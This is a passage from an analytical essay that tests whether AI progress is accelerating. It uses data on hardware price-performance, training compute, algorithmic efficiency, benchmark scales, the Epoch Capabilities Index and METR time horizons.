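Progress in storage slowed too. Computer memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Disk drives had followed "Kryder's law", named after a Seagate executive, which holds that bits per square inch more than double every two years. The 2005 article that introduced the law, quoted in The Register (2014), put the gain in density since 1956 at 50 million times, or one doubling every 1.9 years.

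Floods in Thailand destroyed disk factories in October 2011 and pushed prices up, but the slowdown outlasted the repairs. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2025), in *Data Storage Trends*, give the following yearly changes for 2012–2024:

| Medium | Bits per square inch | Cost per bit | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | +34% | −18% | 3.5 years |
| Hard disks | +8% | −14% | 4.6 years |
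| Magnetic tape | +26% | −14% | 4.6 years |

Disk density grew 8 percent a year, so disks stored about 2.5 times as many bits per square inch in 2024 as in 2012. Kryder's law would have given at least 64 times as many. Purchase records from the storage company Backblaze (2022) are consistent with the cost figures. Its average price per gigabyte fell from 11.4 cents in 2009 to 1.4 cents in November 2022, about three halvings in 13 years. Industry roadmaps forecast faster density growth of 15 percent a year, and according to DSHR's Blog (2025), a new recording method should speed up growth somewhat. The blog also cites a report that disk makers are raising prices because of demand from AI.

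### Whether the accelerating curves predicted better

Kurzweil published a formula that allows a direct check. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005), the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, S, follows a double exponential:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Kurzweil used it to forecast that around 2037 one cent would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. A simple alternative is an exponential that starts from the same level in 2000 and keeps growing at the formula's rate for that year, 78 percent a year.

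*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online essay, extended Kurzweil's chart and put the current doubling time of performance per dollar at 0.93 years. It projected a roughly 1,000-fold improvement by 2030 if the acceleration continued, but only a 10-fold improvement on an exponential trend.

| Test | Accelerating curve | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
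| Growth in MIPS per dollar, 2000–2014 | 6,500 times | 3,100 times | 3,200 times |
| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8–4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Growth in AI-chip performance per dollar, early 2023 to late 2025 | 8 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

The exponential curve is closer to the actual data than the double exponential in all three tests. The first test is the weakest, because Kurzweil already knew part of that record when he published. In the second, the actual range comes from chips that the essay and its commenters list, at different levels of arithmetic precision. Both curves are too high, the exponential by a factor of 3 to 17 and the double exponential by a factor of about 25 to 135. Inflation since 2000 explains less than a factor of two. The third test compares the essay's two projections with Epoch AI's spending-weighted average, although the essay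 was about the best chips available. Nvidia's best chips give a similar result, with performance per dollar increasing 2.9 times over the period.

Nordhaus's rates contradict the essay's claim that anyone who made ten-year forecasts from an exponential trend in the past century would have been consistently and increasingly wrong. A forecaster who extrapolated the previous decade's rate would have been too pessimistic in 1945 and 1985, but too optimistic in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995. A former chip designer who commented on the essay also found a slowdown in more recent data. By his count, performance per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997, again in the next nine years, and again in the eleven years after that.

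High profit margins could be hiding some of the progress. Another commenter cites reports that Nvidia keeps 80 to 90 percent of the price of its AI chips, so prices could fall five- to tenfold if competition removed the margin. The former chip designer replied that those reports probably leave out the costs of testing, packaging and research, so there is less room for cuts. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip at its sale price. A fall in margins would raise performance per dollar once, bending the series upward while it happened, without changing the rate of technical improvement.

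## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

AI developers can improve a model by using more computation to train it or by getting more out of each computation. Researchers have tracked both over time. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, so changes in its growth rate don't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, unlike changes in the growth of a benchmark score. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from the compute that different models needed to reach the same score.

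### Epoch AI's record of training runs

Epoch AI maintains the largest public record of training compute, a database of more than 3,700 machine-learning models since 1950. It marks about 1,100 of them as notable because they set a record on a recognized benchmark, attracted many citations or users, mattered historically, or cost over a million dollars to train. Few early models cost that much, so the cost criterion mostly adds large recent runs, which somewhat steepens the trend in training compute.

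When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30.

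Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025. Its headline figure is growth of 4.4 times a year, but its regression table lists 4.7 times, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. At either rate, compute doubles about every five and a half months. The line explains only 60 percent of the variation, because the notable models include both small academic projects and very large commercial ones. Those from 2017 range from about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10²⁰ training operations.

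Epoch AI earlier estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year for 2010–2022, based on 98 models, and 4.1 a year for 2010 to May 2024, based on 333. The estimate has since risen, but both changes were within the margins of error, so they don't show a steadily rising growth rate.

Training compute grew much more slowly before 2010. *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, by Giattino and Samborska, reports that it doubled about every 21 months before the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. That is about 1.5 times a year, not much faster than the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Because growth then sped up, training compute has grown super-exponentially over the whole record since 1950. The remaining question is whether the growth rate has kept rising since 2010.

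### One exponential, a break or continuing acceleration

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted four curves to its data from 2010 onward: a single exponential, two exponentials joined at a break date, two unconnected exponentials, and a hyperbola. It chose the break date that gave the best fit and compared the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The next table gives each curve's BIC minus that of the single exponential, so a negative number is evidence for the more complex curve.

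| Series | Growth per year, single exponential | Joined pieces | Unconnected pieces | Hyperbola | Growth per year after the break, joined pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 | 5.6 times |
| Ten largest at each date, 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 | 4.2 times |
| Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 | 6.5 times |
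| Ten largest language models, 2017–2024 | 10 times | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 | 5.0 times |

Across the full set of notable models, a single exponential is the preferred fit, but not decisively. A chi-squared test favored a piecewise exponential with a p-value of 0.011, but that value is too small because Epoch AI had searched for the best break date. When Epoch AI resampled its data 1,000 times, the piecewise exponential had the better BIC in 42 percent of the samples and the hyperbola in 24 percent. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

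The data on all notable models are too noisy to show a moderate acceleration in the growth of training compute. A typical model is a factor of about 60 above or below the trend line. If 333 models with that much scatter were spread evenly over the period and had independent errors, growth would have to rise steadily from 2.7 times a year in 2010 to 6.3 times a year in 2024 just to reach statistical significance. This would shorten the doubling time from 8.4 months to 4.5.

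The largest models give a clearer result. Growth in training compute among the ten largest slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018, and a piecewise exponential fit better than a single exponential in every random sample. Epoch AI found much the same for the five largest models, the twenty largest and every number in between. The hyperbola fits these series very badly.

Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly with small groups of chips. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Language models at first used far less computing power than the largest AI systems, caught up around 2020, and then slowed to about the same growth rate as the rest of the field.

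The size of the slowdown depends on a few estimates. Epoch AI left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because including them lowered growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Its 2025 table lists each with about a tenth or less of the compute of GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, so Epoch AI seems to have revised the estimates that made them outliers.

The next table shows how the pace has varied, using runs from the 2025 table that were each the largest up to that date.

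| Run | Date | Operations | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner (vision) | July 2012 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GNMT (translation) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 9.1 times |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (language and images) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 times |
| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 times |

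Other choices of rows would give somewhat different rates, and an error in a single estimate matters when the time between rows is short. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 were off by a factor of three, the last growth rate could be as low as 2.1 times a year or as high as 8.5.

The last row also provides an out-of-sample test. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for forecasts. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, those rates imply 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, and Grok 4 falls within that range. A forecast that assumed the doubling time would keep shrinking would have been too high.

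Whether growth in training compute appears to speed up or slow down depends on when the data series starts. In a series that starts in 1950, growth speeds up around 2010. Among the ten largest models since 2010, growth slows around 2018, and among the ten largest language models since 2017, it slows around 2020. A hyperbola or another smoothly accelerating curve fits the long record only if one ignores these later slowdowns.

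### The newest figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. A rate fitted to six years of data reacts slowly to recent changes. If compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then stopped growing for a year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced data would still show growth of 4.4 times a year, which is within that interval.

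Evidence on individual training runs suggests that growth in compute has at least paused. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. If compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year since then, the largest run would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Developers disclose little about training, so larger runs may exist. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ operations, and describes this as roughly in line with the long-run trend.

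Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably less (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). That is at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute, even though some of these models advanced the state of the art. The figure includes training done after pre-training, the initial run on large amounts of text. According to a reply to the post, the disclosure does not rule out that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable used more.

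Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses why pre-training compute stopped growing for a time after OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Companies needed time to build data centers, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The article calls the result "a pause, not a halt" and presents both limits as temporary.

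Growth in total computing capacity has slowed. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, its size relative to chip sales doubles each year. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies' computing capacity has so far grown faster than the world's supply, but that its growth will depend more directly on chip production as their share rises.

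Spending on compute is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of experiments and of running finished models, so they can keep growing even if the largest training run does not.

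### Chips, spending and run length

Epoch AI divided the growth of compute since 2018 into three physical parts and fitted an exponential to each. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of randomly redrawn samples.

| Component | Growth per year | Range | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
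| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the growth rates because the components multiply. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2 times. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, which affects different components for different models. A fourth component, the fraction of peak speed that developers achieve, has grown about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI has figures for only 22 models.

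Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to *Trends in AI*, the cost of training the leading language models has risen 3.5 times a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2 times a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Higher spending, which pays for both more chips and longer runs, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

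Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated slower cost growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The difference between the two figures does not necessarily mean that spending has accelerated. They followed the most compute-intensive models of every kind, whereas the newer figure covers language models, which were still catching up with the largest AI systems in 2020.

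Run length is the component most likely to stop growing. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the leading models would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. If the other components kept their pace after that, compute growth would fall from 4.2 times a year to 2.7, and the doubling time would rise from about 6 months to 8. Developers would have to add chips faster to keep the old rate.

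### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore grew about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 15 months.

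*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of published results and estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Over the whole period, the gain was about 22,000-fold.

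A fixed score is useful only for a few years, because new models soon reach the top of any benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single ability score C for each model. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where F is the model's training compute, k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same ability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

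Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in size. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and found an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of ability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

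| Model family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5 times (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4 times (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20 times (7–50) |

The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.5-fold yearly gain and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 had such a low k and were suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out, so their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year.

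Another difficulty is deciding which models to follow. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Models that reach a high score by using unusually large amounts of compute can also distort the estimate, because the next developer to match that score with ordinary methods will seem to have made a large gain in efficiency.

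### Whether the gains depend on the scale of training

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing one improvement at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

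Adding published estimates for improvements that they did not test, such as better training data, raised the total gain to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study is nearly 300 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolating this widening gap to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and the other improvements gave 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times higher.

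A power law shows why the gain depends on scale. Suppose the error that more training can remove falls as F^(−α) for the LSTM and as F^(−β) for the Transformer, with β larger than α. A Transformer trained with compute F then matches an LSTM trained with compute proportional to F^(β/α). The Transformer's measured efficiency, relative to the LSTM, is therefore proportional to

F^(β/α − 1)

If β/α were 1.5, for illustration, and developers multiplied compute by 4.1 each year, measured efficiency would double every year even if nobody improved the algorithms.

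The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Applying these results to large language models requires a long extrapolation, because the Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and large language models have billions. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale and assumed that they don't.

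If gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, estimates of those gains partly measure the growth of compute. When compute growth speeds up or slows down, algorithmic progress would also appear to speed up or slow down.

### Whether efficiency is improving faster

The available estimates might give the impression that algorithmic progress has sped up.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Yearly gain | Range |
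|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8–5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined ability score | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 |

The estimates cover different tasks and use different methods, so the rise from 1.7 to 6 does not show an acceleration. The range of the last estimate includes all the others. The 2024 figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill, who argued that correcting for larger models' tendency to use newer algorithms could reduce the 22,000-fold gain about tenfold.

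No single estimate is precise enough to show a rising rate within its own period. In the LLaMA row, for example, b rises by 0.30 a year with a standard error of about 0.09. Splitting the data into an earlier and a later half makes each slope much less certain, because each is fitted to half as many models over half the time. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is about 0.37, so even a change from no progress in the first half to 0.6 a year in the second would not be significant. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes independent errors and a known value of k.

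The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the best candidate for a recent speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. At the usual rate of 2.8 times a year, a tenfold gain takes about 2.2 years. A jump like this raises the growth rate for a while, but the rate can then return to its earlier level.

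### Falling prices for a fixed level of performance

The price of a given level of AI performance is a third, related series. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for leading models. Epoch AI's estimates range from a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance milestone. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes newer research as showing that these prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology. Prices can fall very fast at a constant rate, so this comparison does not show that the decline is accelerating.

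Algorithmic efficiency concerns the computation needed to train a model once, while price is what a customer pays each time the model does a task. The price falls when chips get cheaper, developers find ways to run models with less computation, smaller models match larger ones, or companies accept lower profits. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10, the other causes account for a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7.

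The hundredfold spread in Epoch AI's figures makes it hard to test for acceleration. A researcher who averaged different milestones in different years could find a rising rate simply because the mix had changed. Comparing new milestones with old ones can also make progress seem to accelerate, even if prices for every milestone follow the same path. At first, only one or two expensive models can reach a new milestone, so the price falls steeply when the first cheap model matches them. Older milestones have longer records, which include the slower declines that may follow.

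According to *The Price of Progress*, developers achieved much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks only by using more costly models. Falling prices for old performance levels therefore do not mean that the best performance is getting cheaper.

### Effective compute

Researchers often combine training compute T and algorithmic efficiency A into a single quantity called effective compute:

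E = A · T

It expresses how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of some reference year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

g(E) = g(A) + g(T)

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so it grows exponentially if both grow at constant rates. Its growth rate can rise only if the growth rate of at least one factor rises, and by more than the other's falls. The sum of several technologies, by contrast, can have a rising growth rate even when each technology grows at a constant rate.

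With compute growing 4.2 times a year and efficiency 2.8 times, effective compute grows about 12 times a year and doubles every 3.4 months. This growth is extremely fast, but it is not accelerating. If training runs stop getting longer and compute growth falls to 2.7 times a year, efficiency would have to improve 4.3 times a year just to keep effective compute growing at the same exponential rate.

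Errors in measuring training compute can make algorithmic efficiency (A) appear to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate A as the part of AI progress that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity. If they overlook some of the compute, they credit its effect to the algorithms. Developers can use extra compute to generate training data or to have a larger model teach a smaller one, and Ho and colleagues excluded models taught by larger ones for this reason. If developers relied more on such methods over time and researchers did not count the compute, A would seem to speed up.

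The formula also treats the two factors as independent, which is wrong when the gain from a better algorithm depends on the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if AI systems took over AI research and produced far better algorithms, large gains in ability would have to wait until developers had acquired the necessary compute.

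## Benchmark scores and the choice of scale

Unlike training compute, AI ability has no natural unit. Researchers measure it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored as a percentage. A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long. A score of 5 percent that doubled every year would reach 80 percent after four years and could not double again. Scores usually follow an S-curve instead, and according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

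A benchmark also measures well only near its own level of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty will separate models close to that level but not models far above or below it. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a larger range, but few fall at any one level, so the results are noisier.

The real floor and ceiling are often not 0 and 100 percent. Random guessing scores 25 percent on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100. Epoch AI corrects for both:

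corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

Correcting for flawed problems can change a benchmark score substantially. In the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, 43 percent of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, so the maximum score was 57 percent. Dividing by that maximum raises a raw score of 40 percent to 70 percent, and one of 55 percent to 96 percent. Without the correction, a model that had nearly finished the benchmark would seem to be only about halfway through it.

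### One set of scores on several scales

Even corrected scores need a scale that doesn't stop at 100 percent. One option is to plot the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving of mistakes as equal progress. This suits high scores, since going from 98 to 99 percent halves the mistakes. It works badly for low scores, because a model that improves from 1 to 10 percent only cuts its error rate from 99 to 90 percent.

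Another option is the log-odds. If p is the share of correct answers, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, equal gains multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 1 to 10 percent counts as much as going from 90 to 99 percent, because the odds rise 11-fold in both cases.

A third option is the time horizon, measured here at 50 percent reliability. The table applies these scales to an invented benchmark on which the best score rises for three years. The last column is for the case where every task takes a human expert one hour and the odds of success double whenever the model's time horizon doubles.

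| Year | Score | Error rate | Log of error rate | Log-odds | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | −0.22 | −1.39 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | −1.61 | 1.39 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 94.1% | 5.9% | −2.83 | 2.77 | 16 hours |

Growth in the raw score slows, with gains of 30 points, then 30, then 14. The log-odds rise by the same amount each year, and the time horizon quadruples each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. But the error rate falls by a larger fraction each year. The average number of questions per mistake goes from 1.25 to 2, 5 and 17, and its doubling time shrinks from 18 months to 9 and then 7. The same four scores therefore show super-exponential growth when plotted as questions per mistake and a slowdown when plotted as raw scores.

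The error rate bends because the number of questions per mistake equals 1 plus the odds of success. When the odds grow exponentially, this total curves upward on a logarithmic scale, as does the sum of several technologies that grow exponentially at different rates. The acceleration fades once the odds are much larger than 1.

Any scale that stretches differences between scores near 0 and 100 percent also amplifies the noise in those scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.06 at a score of 50 percent and 0.32 at 99 percent, where the estimate depends on about ten wrong answers.

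### Item response theory

Log-odds on a single benchmark stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, connects easy and hard tests by estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where tactics puzzles have Elo ratings as well as players. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

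P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When θ equals b, the probability is 50 percent. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives a(θ − b), so for a single benchmark, ability is the log-odds stretched by 1/a and shifted by b.

Models that take more than one test link those tests to a common scale. Suppose the year-3 model in the table has an ability of 2.77 on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If it scores 20 percent on a new benchmark with the same discrimination, the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 4.16. A later model that scores 80 percent on the new benchmark has an ability of 5.55. The first benchmark could barely have measured this gain, because the later model would score 99.6 percent on it.

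The estimate of a benchmark's discrimination, a, matters as much as the score. A rise from 20 to 80 percent is a gain of 2.77 in ability if a is 1, but only 1.39 if a is 2. If a researcher assumes that an older and a newer benchmark have the same discrimination, but the newer one's is twice as high, progress will seem to double in speed once models switch to it.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

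The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to whole benchmarks. In the original version, Ho and colleagues gave each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that plays the role of *a*. They fitted these values to bring predicted scores as close as possible to actual ones, with a penalty on extreme values. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

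Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one common-sense reasoning benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a more convenient scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These choices only shift and stretch the axis, so they can't create or remove a bend in the trend.

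Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It corrects for guessing and known errors, takes each model's best result on each benchmark, and leaves out models released before 2023 or with fewer than four scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Because every value comes from one joint fit, Epoch AI warns that a model's score may change when results for other models are added. New benchmarks are the most likely source of revisions. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, since few models do well enough on them to show where the curve rises. Later data are therefore likely to change the most recent part of the trend, which matters most for detecting acceleration.

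Averaging benchmark scores into an index also makes the result depend on another arbitrary choice, how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would about double its weight in the index, even though the questions would be the same.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explain 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which the second most important pattern in the scores, after general ability, was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number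 with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Four of the ten runs of this model converged on a second solution, which moved the dates at which AI passes various human levels by months to years.

### How METR turns successes into hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon because benchmark progress was hard to relate to practical effects. METR uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can grade. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The version of the suite released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. METR lacked reliable times for 29 percent of them and used experts' estimates.

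Each AI model attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. If p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α is higher for abler models, and β says how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the two terms cancel:

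h = 2^(α/β)

For a higher reliability, the right-hand side must equal the log-odds of that reliability, which is 1.39 for 80 percent. If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

The formula comes from item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a human in place of the task's difficulty. Ability becomes log₂ h, so a steady rise in ability appears as exponential growth in hours.

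A horizon describes an average over tasks of a given length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

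*How to game the METR plot* (2025), an online essay, objects that the curve depends on very few tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, but its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on all six tasks of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. But by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and the title of its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

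The essay also argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees an exponential trend. It cites as evidence that overall accuracy, with β fixed at 0.7, reproduces the trend without any information about which tasks a model solved. A METR researcher replied that other curves also give exponential growth, and that the growth arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. For example, if a suite covers ten doublings of task length with a tenth of its tasks in each, every 10-point gain in score doubles the horizon. The exponential shape is thus a real finding about how AI success relates to human time, but it contains little information beyond the score.

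Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, whereas systematic errors could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is less sensitive because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test for one bias, which is that METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. That would make long tasks look too short compared with easy ones, which would understate the newest models' horizons and make the trend too flat.

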